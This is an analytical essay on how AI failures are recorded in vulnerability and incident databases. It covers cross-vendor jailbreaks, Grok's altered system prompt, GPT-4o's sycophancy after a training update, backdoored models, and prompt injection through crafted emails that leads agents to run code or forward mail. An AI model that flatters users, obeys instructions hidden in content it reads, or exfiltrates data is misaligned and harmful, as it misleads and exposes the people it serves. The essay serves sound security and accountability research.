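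If a service has both trained refusals and an output filter, both must fail before the user receives a forbidden answer. The note claims a "systemic weakness" because almost the same wording worked on every service. Similar training methods might explain this, since competitors do not normally share system prompts or filters, but filters from different companies can also miss the same wording. The services are also not all independent, because Microsoft has built Copilot on OpenAI's models. A flaw in how OpenAI trained those models could affect both Copilot and ChatGPT, while a flaw in ChatGPT's filter need not affect Copilot.

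According to the note, vendors "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak". A vendor could do this by retraining the model or by adding a filter that recognises the jailbreak's wording. If it only added a filter, the model would be as easy to trick as before, and any product that used it without the filter would remain exposed. A company that builds on one of these models can't tell from the note whether the repair protects its own product.

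The text lists DeepSeek as affected by both jailbreaks, but the vendor status field shows "Not Affected" for one and "Unknown" for the other. In its reply, DeepSeek accepts that the example it received was a "traditional jailbreak attack" but denies that this amounts to "an architectural-level vulnerability". "Not Affected" therefore seems to reflect DeepSeek's view of what counts as a vulnerability, much as the "disputed" tag on Ray reflects Anyscale's. A security team that sorted products by status would conclude that the jailbreak fails on DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek never claimed this.

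Readers can learn even less about the other companies. The note mentions statements from "various affected vendors" but prints only DeepSeek's. Six vendors are listed as "Unknown", with a line explaining that CERT/CC has received no statement from them. Microsoft is missing from the vendor list, although its Copilot is one of the affected services.

### When a leaked system prompt is invented

DeepSeek also responds to an accusation that appears nowhere else in the note. In the example sent to the company, the chatbot had apparently revealed a "system prompt" and "internal parameters". DeepSeek dismissed both as hallucinations, meaning the model had made them up, and concluded that no information had leaked.

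A chatbot can leak its system prompt to a user because the prompt is part of the model's input. But the model can also invent one that looks authentic, especially when the user keeps asking for it. A genuine leak means the product failed to protect the deployer's instructions. An invented prompt contains no secrets, and anyone who uses it to explain the chatbot's behaviour is blaming instructions that never existed.

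DeepSeek has an interest in denying a leak, and the note does not include the supposed prompt, so readers cannot check whether the leak was real. A tester who had the text could ask the model for its prompt in many new conversations, and a real one should come back almost word for word. An invented prompt is more likely to vary, but a model can repeat the same invention, so consistency isn't proof. DeepSeek releases the weights of many of its models, which allows a better test. A tester could run the same model with no system prompt, and any prompt it still "revealed" would be invented.

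The same doubt applies to the description that someone persuaded Gemini to give of its own prompt rewriting. Ars Technica reasonably treated the description as consistent with how such systems work, but a language model trained on text about OpenAI's technique could have produced a consistent description without using the technique.

### Grok: a changed system prompt

Readers can check whether a record identifies the right layer only when the cause of the failure is public. Two developers published such a cause in spring 2025.

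On 14 May, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement posted the next day and reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, bypassing the usual review. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, add further checks and monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day.

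The timing fits this account. The remarks started suddenly, and heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem was over within hours, which would be quick for retraining. But xAI did not show the altered text or explain how one person could change it unnoticed. The public has only the company's word, and a company might prefer to blame one unauthorised edit rather than its model.

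xAI now has a public collection of its Grok prompts, which ought to make such claims easier to check. It proved incomplete within two months. After Grok posted antisemitic messages in July, xAI published a retrospective that quoted the prompt it held responsible. Willison, a software developer who follows language models closely, found that a sentence in that quotation was missing from the history of published prompts. He attributed the gap to xAI's practice of updating the collection by hand.

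The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072* describes Grok's remarks accurately but gives no cause. The editors had access to that information, since at least nine of the 22 attached headlines mention an unauthorised change, an employee's action or tampering. A language model classified the main cause as "Human" and the intent as "Intentional", which is closer to xAI's account but still doesn't identify the prompt.

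The attached news stories are not entirely reliable about the layer either. Futurism reported in its headline that someone had tampered with Grok's "code". A system prompt is ordinary text, but the confusion is understandable because xAI's own statement refers to a "code review process for prompt changes". CNN reported that the company had blamed a "rogue employee". That phrase is not in the statement VentureBeat reproduces, but it appears in a reply from Grok to a user, which attributed the prompt change to "some rogue employee". CNN may have had another source, but a chatbot's account of its own failure could enter a database built on news in this way.

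The OECD's monitor is more misleading. Its entry *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025) attributes the remarks to an "AI glitch" and a "malfunction" that ended after "backend adjustments". If xAI's account is right, the model was following its prompt. "Malfunction" could fairly describe the whole service, but it could easily lead a reader to look for a defect in the model. "Backend adjustments" might mean restoring the prompt or any other change on xAI's servers.

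The monitor's entry also includes a later episode of Holocaust denial, but xAI's statement of 15 May covers only a response on one political topic. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) mentions both episodes together and then gives the unauthorised change as xAI's explanation. Combining episodes in one entry makes it hard to tell which behaviour a published cause applies to.

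### GPT-4o: a training update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, a tendency called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. In the final stage, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

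OpenAI presented this as an early assessment. It added that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which is part of the application around the model, sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's account is still much clearer than Google's account of Gemini, because it identifies the training stage and the new signal, and explains how the signal probably did harm.

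Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A successful repair in one layer shows only that the layer can influence the behaviour, so an outside observer who saw ChatGPT improve after the prompt edit might have wrongly blamed the prompt.

A reader of OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, could have suspected any of three layers, because the company promised to refine "core training techniques and system prompts" and to build more guardrails. OpenAI also had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle, so an outsider would not have known to look for a new model.

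The AIID seems to have no entry for the GPT-4o update. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists the 83 incidents that the database added in April and May 2025, including Grok's remarks but not the update. The update is also missing from the incidents that the database links to GPT-4o by name. This may be because the database organises entries around events that harmed someone, while the update slightly changed an unknown number of conversations. But Incident 645 exists mainly because of damage to Google's reputation, and OpenAI's embarrassment could have qualified on the same grounds.

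The closest entries, both in the AI Incident Database, concern people whose delusions chatbots allegedly encouraged. *Incident 1106* covers cases from March to June 2025, and *Incident 1253* covers mental health crises among ChatGPT users more broadly. Neither description identifies a layer or mentions the April update. Information about the update is again easy to find, because the database's copy of a New York Times article attached to Incident 1253 discusses it.

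However, these entries should not all name the April training update as the cause. The AI Incident Database's Incident 1569 concerns a man who allegedly spent weeks discussing religious delusions with GPT-4o and took an overdose on 28 March 2025, four weeks before the update. Some of the cases in Incident 1106 also began before the update, and others came after OpenAI withdrew it. Earlier training may have made GPT-4o sycophantic to a lesser degree, but OpenAI's explanation of one update doesn't establish that.

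Descriptions of the wider pattern tend to be vague about its origin. In the roundup for June and July, Atherton refers to the systems' "tendency" toward sycophancy without saying where it comes from. The machine-written justification in OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) attributes the harm to the AI's "malfunction or design", which covers nearly every possibility. This wording is more honest than a guess, but the text still says that the malfunction or design played a "pivotal role".

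The AIID did not name a wrong layer in either case, but a reader would not learn the right one from its descriptions. All the records discussed here are about AI products. They cannot show how often AI records get the layer wrong, because the selection favours cases with unusually good evidence.

### What a wrong layer costs

The choice of layer determines who has to act and who else should worry.

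| Suspected layer | Fix it implies | Who must act | Who else is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Retrain the model or restore an earlier version | Developer | Other products that use the same version, and anyone running its downloaded weights |
| System prompt | Correct the text and control who can edit it | Deployer | Only products that share the prompt |
| Prompt rewriting | Change the rule for adding words, or show users the result | Deployer | Other features that use the same rewriting step |
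| Separate filter | Adjust or replace the filter | Deployer or the filter's supplier | Other customers of the same filter |

If people had blamed Grok's remarks on training, every company building on xAI's models would have had reason to test its own product for the same fault. They would have learned little from those tests, because their products did not use the altered prompt. They might also have missed the more useful lesson that one unreviewed edit to a prompt can change what a chatbot tells millions of people.

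If GPT-4o's flattery had been blamed on ChatGPT's system prompt, owners of other products running the updated model would have felt safe because they had their own prompts, even though their products could have inherited the flattery. OpenAI might also have stopped after its quick edit to the prompt. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that experts saw "no easy fix" for AI that is too eager to please.

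Blaming the wrong layer misdirects the debate about Gemini. Critics who accept the explanation that training failed will ask for better data and more careful training. But if hidden additions to prompts produced the pictures, critics should ask why users could not see what the product had added to their requests.

Some failures need repairs in two layers. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI removed a directive from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data, and that the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. By his account, the prompt triggered the messages, but the model had learned the toxic content in training. Removing the directive may stop the messages for now, but another badly chosen instruction could bring them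 back. A record that named only the prompt would correctly describe what changed but overstate how fully the change fixed the problem.

### Whether editors could know

In defence of incident databases, their editors work from news, and reporters often don't know which layer failed. On the day of Grok's remarks, the news site 404 Media asked xAI for an explanation, received no reply, and asked experts to speculate. Its article describes language models as "black boxes" that are trained on large datasets and are harder to steer than one might think. This is a fair general description, but a hurried editor could take it as a diagnosis of a training problem. Atherton acknowledges that the AIID's data is "bounded by what enters public view".

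This defence justifies only entries that don't name a layer. An editor who could not know why Gemini drew those pictures had no good reason to put "Training Failures" in the title. "Failures in Gemini's image generation and answers" would have described the same events without guessing at the cause.

The defence also gets weaker with time. Two days after Grok's remarks, 404 Media added xAI's explanation to the top of its article, and the AIID's copy includes the addition. The AIID's editors could have added to Incident 1072 that xAI attributed the remarks to an unauthorised change to the prompt. This would report the company's claim without endorsing it, as the database already does when it lists developers and deployers as "alleged". Attribution matters because companies have an interest in where the blame falls. Google stressed that the Gemini app was separate from its underlying models,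 and DeepSeek preferred to describe a system prompt as invented rather than leaked.

Where even the developer's statement is ambiguous, editors could write "unknown". If a description simply doesn't mention a layer, readers can't tell whether the editor found the evidence inconclusive or never considered the question. Security databases already allow for such uncertainty. CERT/CC gave the status "Unknown" to vendors that had not replied, and the CVE Program now lets CNAs leave a cause unspecified. The AIID has separate labels for technical causes, but they cover only some incidents, and most readers will see the title and description first.

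Editors might mark most entries "unknown", which would make the field useless for finding, say, every failure caused by a system prompt. A search that returned guesses would be worse, because the user could not tell them from findings. A more serious risk is that entries marked "unknown" never get updated. CERT/CC last updated all six of its "Unknown" vendor entries on 25 April 2025, the day it published the note.

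Recording when and why an editor marked the layer as unknown would reduce that risk. For Grok, an editor could have written on 14 May that the layer was unknown because xAI had not replied, then replaced this with the company's explanation a day later. For Gemini, the reason would be that Google had not explained what it meant by "tuning", so anyone returning to the entry would know what to ask the company.

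## Whether a flaw belongs to the model or to the application around it

An incident database can leave the faulty layer unstated, but a CVE record must list at least one product. For an AI flaw, the CNA therefore has to decide whether to list the model or the software around it. That choice determines who receives the warning and whether they can act on it by installing a patch or switching to another version of the model.

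A CNA can sometimes avoid choosing between the model and the application. Microsoft's record for EchoLeak names Microsoft 365 Copilot as a whole, and Microsoft could repair any part of it. The choice is harder when one organisation publishes a model's weights, another writes the framework that loads and runs them, and a third builds an application on top. Each has its own version numbers and can repair only its own part.

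### NVIDIA's argument against CVEs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts proposed CVEs for models into three categories. Some are flaws in the software that wraps or serves the model, such as insecure handling of user sessions. Others are supply chain problems, such as tampered weights or a compromised download site, which NVIDIA would handle by checking where files come from. The rest are statistical behaviours, such as memorising training data or misreading an image that someone has subtly altered. NVIDIA regards these as inherent to models and expects application designers to limit the damage.

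The argument that a flaw lies outside the model is most convincing for malicious model files. Many developers distribute models in pickle, a Python file format that can run code when opened, so an attacker can hide a harmful program in the file. Converting the same weights to a safer format removes the danger, so the fault lies in the format and the software that treats it as safe, though victims may blame the model.

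In less clear cases, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users recognise and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. For example, an attacker with unlimited access can imitate a model by collecting its answers and training a copy on them. This works on models in general, so a CVE record for one of them would not help its users.

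NVIDIA compares such attacks to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input such as a web form and works out secret data one bit at a time from the website's responses. The database runs the commands as designed, and the vulnerability is in the application, which should have checked the text before passing it on. By analogy, a model that responds to a malicious prompt is working as designed, and the application should have controlled who could query it and how.

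NVIDIA makes one exception, for models given a backdoor through malicious examples planted in their training data. Such a model behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. The poisoned weights are a specific file with a reproducible fault, and NVIDIA accepts that a CVE may be appropriate, although it often prefers supply chain measures here too.

NVIDIA supplies both models and frameworks, so it has an interest in which of the two the records are assigned to. Its rule would assign most records to its frameworks rather than its models. This adds little burden for NVIDIA, because flaws in frameworks already receive CVE records.

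The database comparison is weaker for prompt injection than for copying a model. A programmer can send commands and user text to a database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command, which fixes the flaw completely. A language model receives its instructions and any outside text as one input, and application developers have no equally reliable way to keep them apart. They can restrict what the model can do after reading a malicious email, but they can't guarantee that it will ignore the email.

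NVIDIA's first test also depends heavily on what "intended" means. NVIDIA says a jailbroken model applies its parameters as trained, but every output follows from the model's parameters, so by this standard a model could hardly ever fail. If the developer trained the model to refuse a request and it complies, one could just as well call that a failure. Many jailbreaks would still not qualify for a CVE, because a forbidden answer need not compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability.

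### When a model failure deserves an identifier

Suppose version 1.0 of a downloadable model reveals a stranger's medical details, memorised in training, whenever someone enters a certain prompt, and version 1.1 does not. This is a breach of confidentiality. Users can tell from the version number whether they have the problem, and they can fix it by switching to 1.1. An identifier would let the developer, the finder and every company using the model refer to the same fault, and would let scanners look for it.

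When a model leaks its training data, blaming the application would help little, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the application's filters. NVIDIA's suggested remedies include differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. Developers usually apply it during training, so a company that downloads the finished model generally cannot add it.

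NVIDIA's exception for backdoors strengthens this case. A poisoned model qualifies because its fault is reproducible and confined to particular weights, and the same is true of the model that leaks medical details. Whether the fault was planted deliberately matters for finding the culprit, but not for a user choosing a version. If NVIDIA applied its second test consistently, some accidental failures would also qualify.

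The CVE Program intends an identifier to give people a common name for a problem, and that purpose can include flaws in models. At the program's July 2026 forum, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security also described CVE as a solution to a naming problem, although he was arguing against panic over rising numbers, not discussing models. People may need a name for a flaw before anyone knows how to fix it.

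AI Village is a community of hackers and researchers interested in AI security. Its *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* sets out the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine-learning flaws outside the usual definition of a vulnerability, though its author describes the process as mostly untested. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for bringing new AI vulnerability standards into the CVE Program but does not specify whether the records should name models. The company sells security products and might gain from a larger catalogue of AI flaws.

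A vulnerability identifier for a model makes most sense when the model's weights don't change, other people can reproduce the failure, and another version doesn't have it. It makes less sense for a hosted model that the company can change without notice, or for an attack that works nearly everywhere. CERT/CC found that almost the same jailbreak wording worked on eight services. Eight separate CVE records might have encouraged users to switch from one vulnerable service to another.

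Even when model weights are fixed, it can be hard to show that a newer version is safe. The new model may refuse the original prompt but comply with a paraphrase, in which case a record listing it as unaffected would be misleading. A software patch can also be incomplete, as with redis-py, but anyone could read that patch and see which cases it missed, whereas testers can only check a model by trying more prompts.

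### The CVE Program's draft playbook

The CVE Program has been working on this question since it formed an AI working group in August 2024, according to the security company Zafran. Minutes of the CVE Board (2024) record that in December a board member wanted guidance urgently, because outside organisations might otherwise define the scope of AI CVEs inconsistently. The working group then surveyed its members on the specific cases in which they would assign a CVE, and reported "surprisingly mixed results" to the CVE Board (2025) in January. The minutes contain no figures, but if specialists in the working group disagreed, CNAs with less experience of AI probably would too.

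The group's main product is a playbook for deciding when an AI flaw should receive an identifier. It planned to review a first draft in May 2025, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records, according to the CVE Board (2025). By a later Board meeting, it expected the draft in July.

The draft reached the CVE Board (2025) on 1 October. It is meant for organisations releasing products that contain AI, and covers problems such as prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The working group stressed that most problems arise in applications, not models. NVIDIA's position is close to this but leaves less room for exceptions. Board members wanted the draft to distinguish vulnerabilities precisely from weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post.

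The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook since then, so CNAs outside the group have had to work without it. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* reports the group's early conclusion that a prompt injection can merit a CVE if it exposes personal data or hidden functions. This resembles the CVE Program's existing advice on detector evasion.

When guidance is unclear, the result can depend on who handles the report. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) discussed a case in which one CNA, a vendor, did not consider a reported problem a vulnerability. Another CNA agreed with the researcher and eventually published the record. The minutes do not name the parties or indicate whether AI was involved, but the case shows that a vendor's refusal is not always final. Board members also clarified that a CNA has 72 hours to assign an identifier, counted from when it decides that a vulnerability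 exists. A vendor that is unsure whether a model's behaviour counts as a vulnerability can therefore take much longer.

### Open WebUI's rule for harmful output

Projects that receive reports about AI need rules before the playbook is ready. Open WebUI, the chat application whose withdrawn CVE records remained in other databases, has written its own. Under *LLM Output Unpredictability*, its maintainers reject reports whose whole impact is that a model produced bad content or misused a capability it already had. They see nothing they could fix in such cases, because no change to Open WebUI's code could guarantee that a model never produces harmful output.

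Open WebUI's policy covers a report when the crafted input exposes a flaw in the application's own code or controls. Its examples include a prompt injection that leads to code execution or extra privileges, and the bypass of a permission check. In such cases the maintainers treat the model as a trigger for an ordinary software bug. The policy would therefore cover a document whose hidden text makes the application run commands on the server, but not a chatbot that someone persuades to write insults.

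The rule is harder to apply when an attacker does harm entirely through permitted actions. A user may be allowed both to read confidential files and to open web pages. Open WebUI points out that a model can never do more than the user it works for, but a model following hidden instructions could use these two permissions together to send the files to an outsider. EchoLeak worked in much this way, combining Copilot's search with the browser's loading of images.

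Open WebUI's maintainers could reject a report like EchoLeak as misuse of an allowed capability, or accept it as data access through the application's code. Their decision would probably depend on whether they considered it a flaw for the application to load an image from an address written by the model. The maintainers of another project with the same behaviour could reasonably decide differently, and then only one of the two projects would have a CVE record.

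### The LangChain dispute

LangChain is an open-source framework for building applications on language models, and its GmailToolkit lets a model work with a Gmail account. On 29 July 2025, MITRE published a record stating that an attacker could use a crafted email to run any code through the toolkit. MITRE marked the record as disputed five days later. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025), the supplier objects that the code-execution flaw was introduced by "user-written code" that did not follow LangChain's security practices.

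LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to give a model as few permissions as possible, run it in an isolated environment, and assume that it may use any access it has. If a model's database password allows deletion, for example, they should assume that it may delete data. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2026, excludes problems that affect only LangChain's users "without a LangChain-controlled vulnerability". It also usually excludes prompt injection, unless the finder demonstrates that an attacker could exploit it.

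LangChain's objection is plausible. A toolkit for handling email should not run code by itself, so some other component probably executed what the model wrote. The record doesn't identify that component. Repeating the finder's attack using only LangChain's own code would settle the dispute, because LangChain is wrong if the attack still runs code.

Even if LangChain is right about code execution, a lesser problem may remain. *Security Vulnerability*, a post on LangChain's forum asking when a fix would be available, describes how a malicious email could make an email agent forward the victim's messages or send new ones. The agent needs only the ability to read and send mail. LangChain could reply that the developer chose to grant both permissions, but developers use such a toolkit because they want a model to handle email. The CVE record may therefore be wrong about the consequence but still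 point to a real risk.

The user was also waiting for a release that might never come, because LangChain cannot patch code that its customers wrote. The user could have learned this from the dispute note, but some copies of the record lack it. NVD's *CVE-2025-46059 Detail* (2025) includes the note, and NVD has not added its own score. GitHub's *GHSA-3G6X-VQ45-V2JV* (2025) rates the flaw as critical and omits the note. A comparison with the change history in ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025) shows that GitHub updated this advisory just after the dispute began and included the two links that MITRE had added with the note. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46059* doesn't mention the dispute either, and lists no mitigation that meets Red Hat's criteria.

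The databases also list different products. MITRE's record gives the product as "n/a", although its description mentions LangChain. Averlon's *CVE-2025-46059* lists langchain-core, the framework's central package, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-31216* (2025) lists "Emailtoolkit" from an unknown vendor. If LangChain's account is correct, all of these are wrong, because the vulnerable product is whatever application contained the unsafe code. Other developers may have made the same mistake in their own applications, but no single product name covers them.

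A flaw in AgenticMail, which connects AI agents to email, was much easier to assign. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-57495* describes how a stranger's email could put text into the prompt of an agent that could run commands and edit files. AgenticMail checked the sender's identity on one route into the agent but not on another, more powerful one. The attack was a prompt injection, as in the LangChain record, but here the check was missing from the supplier's own code, so the record could name the affected packages and the versions that fix them.

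Grouping records by the name of a model can hide whether a flaw belongs to the model or to the application around it. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, by the security company Expel, counts 50 CVEs "associated with Claude", Anthropic's model. Users can fix the top three by updating Claude Code, a programming tool built around the model. Someone who read only the total might think that Claude itself had 50 known vulnerabilities.

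### What 264 AI vendors accept

Vendors' disclosure policies affect which flaws get recorded, because a finder usually reports to the vendor first. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched for the policies on company websites, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. The study measures what vendors promise to consider and does not examine CVE records, so it can't show how many AI flaws go unrecorded.

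Of the 264 vendors, 168 (64%) had some way for outsiders to report a vulnerability, though 21 of these offered only a contact address or similar channel. Only 48 vendors (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant text from these 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

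The 18% figure is not the share of vendors that accept reports of AI flaws. Tripadvisor, which made the earliest policy change in the study, mentioned its AI product in 2018 in order to exclude it. The code editor company Cursor had no AI terms in its policy but still patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. A vendor may see no need for special AI rules if it already treats stolen data or unauthorised commands as a vulnerability, whatever the method of attack.

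Piao and colleagues also counted how often policies placed particular kinds of AI flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassed authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

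These numbers are small, so a few changed policies could alter the percentages considerably. The paper gives the acceptance rate for hallucinations as both 17% and 14%, and the counts support 14%. Even so, it is clear that vendors are generally willing to accept reports of unauthorized access to data or functions, and much less willing to accept reports about a model's output.

The vendors' reasons for refusing resemble NVIDIA's. Seven described the behaviour as expected, eight wanted more evidence of impact, and five objected that such problems were hard to reproduce. OpenAI argued that it could not fix these issues "directly", and Google argued that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible. But not all developers regard the problem as hopeless. Anthropic has extended its bug bounty to jailbreaks in the hope of improving safeguards.

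Nine of the ten vendor disclosure policies that mention model extraction place it in scope. NVIDIA, by contrast, attributes extraction to poor access control and does not think it justifies a CVE for the model. These positions are compatible, because a company may pay to learn about a threat to its intellectual property without wanting a public record that customers are expected to act on. A vendor's acceptance of a report under its disclosure policy is therefore a poor predictor of whether a CVE record will follow.

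Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, up to the end of 2024, that involved companies in their sample. The policies stress technical flaws, while the researchers conclude that most incidents concern content safety. "Most" is an overstatement, since discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, a total of 41%. Content problems would be a majority only if they included some of the 25% of incidents that concerned failures and limitations of AI systems.

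The mismatch is still large, since only 5% of vendors accept reports about harmful content. Some of the mismatch arises because the incident database relies on news, and journalists are much more likely to cover a chatbot that makes racist remarks than a data leak that the vendor fixes quietly. Technical flaws may therefore cause a larger share of the harm than the incident figures suggest.

Someone who finds a repeatable way to make a model produce dangerous falsehoods may be unable to get a CVE record for it. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct such reports to a separate form or address and pay no reward for them. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these problems and share the data with outside researchers.

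## Weakness labels: naming the consequence instead of the cause

Once a CNA has accepted a flaw and listed a product, someone has to classify the mistake that caused the flaw. Most records use a label from the CWE catalogue, which MITRE maintains. Developers use the labels to look for similar mistakes in their own code, and researchers use them to test scanners and train tools that detect a particular type of flaw. If the labels are wrong, a researcher who collects every record labelled as SQL injection will include other kinds of flaws and miss some SQL injection flaws.

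A label should name the root cause. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) summarises MITRE's guidance as choosing the most specific type that fits and avoiding labels that only describe what an attacker gains. The catalogue is a hierarchy, with broad types such as "improper input validation" above narrower ones. MITRE marks each entry as allowed, discouraged or prohibited for labelling, and it discourages many of the broad ones.

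The rule is easy to break because CVE descriptions often focus on the attack. CVE-2026-26014 concerns software that encrypts data with AES-GCM, a common encryption method. Each message needs a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. The software chose its nonces at random, so two messages could get the same one. An attacker who finds a repeated nonce can work out the authentication key and forge messages. The cause is nonce reuse, which has its own label, CWE-323, but the NVD labels the flaw CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information.

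CWE-200 accurately describes the consequence, since the key does leak. But the label is little use to a developer, who might check the access controls and never look at how the software picks nonces. The record's description includes the phrase "the reuse of a nonce", so the analyst could have found the right label without reading any code.

### How the 2026 audit worked

Nong and colleagues built CWEAgent, a program that checks labels in bulk. A classifier trained on NVD labels would have learned the NVD's mistakes, so they had a language model write a structured profile of each of the 842 CWE types that MITRE allows for labelling. Each profile covers the root cause, the conditions that trigger the flaw, the security rule it breaks, its effects, and the types that people might confuse with it.

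For each CVE, a second language model writes a profile in the same format, using the description, advisories, the patch and the affected code. CWEAgent narrows the 842 types to a shortlist, scores each candidate from 0 to 100 and picks the best match. If its confidence is low, it gathers more evidence and tries again, up to three times in all. Where possible, it uses versions of the record and web pages from before anyone assigned a label, so it can't copy the answer.

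When CWEAgent and the NVD assign different labels, an arbitrator model from a different company classifies the disagreement in one of three ways: the NVD label is also defensible, the evidence contradicts the NVD label, or the NVD label is right and CWEAgent's is wrong.

On a test set of 100 CVEs, CWEAgent chose the correct label 85% of the time, or 92% if defensible alternatives count. The same language model scored 46% when it had to answer in one step, so gathering evidence and comparing candidates added 39 percentage points. The test was fairly easy, though, because two of the researchers picked the cases by hand and kept only those where both thought the NVD label was clearly right. This excluded ambiguous flaws, which are the hardest to label.

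### What the audit found

Nong and colleagues then ran CWEAgent on 15,556 CVEs published between 2017 and 2026. All concern open-source software with a public repair on GitHub.

| Outcome | CVEs | Share | Verdict on the NVD label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7,732 | 49.70% | Same as CWEAgent's choice |
| Overlapping types | 3,890 | 25.01% | Defensible, but broader, narrower or closely related |
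| Alternative reading | 990 | 6.36% | Defensible from another point of view |
| Contradicted by the evidence | 564 | 3.63% | Probably wrong |
| CWEAgent's own error | 2,380 | 15.30% | Right |

By the audit's verdicts, the NVD label was right or defensible in about 96% of cases, so the first figure does not mean that half of the NVD's labels are wrong. Another 31.37% are defensible, and CWEAgent was wrong in the remaining 15.30%.

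The exact-match rate is also low because about 16% of the labels are ones that MITRE discourages or prohibits. CWEAgent could choose only from allowed types, so it could never match these labels. Without them, the rate would be roughly 59%. Such labels are rarely false, but they are often too vague to help. "Improper input validation" could describe hundreds of bugs, so a developer still has to open the patch to learn what happened.

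Overlaps in the catalogue explain many of the other mismatches. Only 22% of labels for "use after free" matched exactly, but 93% were exact or defensible. Since October 2026, MITRE's catalogue has been able to mark two weakness types as overlapping (*News & Events*, 2026), which may make some of these cases easier to recognise.

Nong and colleagues conflate the NVD's errors with CWEAgent's when they discuss trends. They report that exact and defensible labels fell from 86–88% in 2017–2018 to 78–81% in 2023–2026, and present this as a decline in labelling quality. Most of the fall comes from CWEAgent's mistakes, which rose from 13% of cases in 2017 to 19% in 2026. The share of labels contradicted by the evidence was 1% in 2017, peaked at 6% in 2019 and was 3% in 2026, which is weak evidence that the NVD's labels are getting worse.

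### From 564 flagged labels to 434 confirmed errors

Two of the researchers checked all 564 contradicted labels by hand. They gave the most weight to the patch, then the advisory, the description and any demonstration of the attack. They confirmed an error only if the strongest available evidence contradicted the label. They found 434 errors, or 2.8% of the CVEs in the audit, and judged the other 130 labels imprecise but defensible. The two reviewers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. The NVD acknowledged their list.

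In an earlier test, 42 of the 43 labels the arbitrator flagged were real errors, compared with only 77% in the audit. This is probably because half of the test cases were known errors, whereas errors are rare in the NVD. When thousands of labels are correct, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

The true error rate is probably higher than 2.8%, because the arbitrator missed eight of the 50 known errors in its test. It also had instructions to accept a disagreement in which one label names the root cause and the other the resulting impact, although MITRE's rule is strict about that distinction. Of the 448 CVEs labeled CWE-200 (information exposure) in the audit, none matched exactly, but the arbitrator accepted three quarters of them as defensible. Some of those may well resemble the nonce case. Nong and colleagues confirmed about 100 labels that name a consequence instead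 of a cause, and they would probably have confirmed many more under a stricter reading of MITRE's rule.

### Six kinds of error

The researchers sorted the confirmed errors into six patterns.

| Pattern | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence instead of cause | 23.1% | Nonce reuse labelled as information exposure |
| Right family, wrong sub-type | 21.3% | Reading past the end of a buffer labelled as writing past it |
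| Injection into the wrong interpreter | 19.5% | Injected Python code labelled as a database query |
| Confused access control | 15.3% | A login linked to the wrong account labelled as a missing login |
| Discouraged label in the wrong branch | 10.3% | An unchecked language setting labelled "business logic errors" |
| Extra label without support | 7.8% | Script injection in a web page also labelled as command injection |

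A further 3.9% involve files and paths. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%.)

The buffer example is CVE-2022-1160, a flaw in the text editor Vim. Its description mentions a "heap buffer overflow" but doesn't specify whether the program reads or writes outside its memory. Writing can let an attacker take over the program, while reading more often leaks data or causes a crash. Output from a memory-checking tool and the patch both show a read, but the NVD label is for a write. An analyst with only the description would have had to guess, so this error began in the source report.

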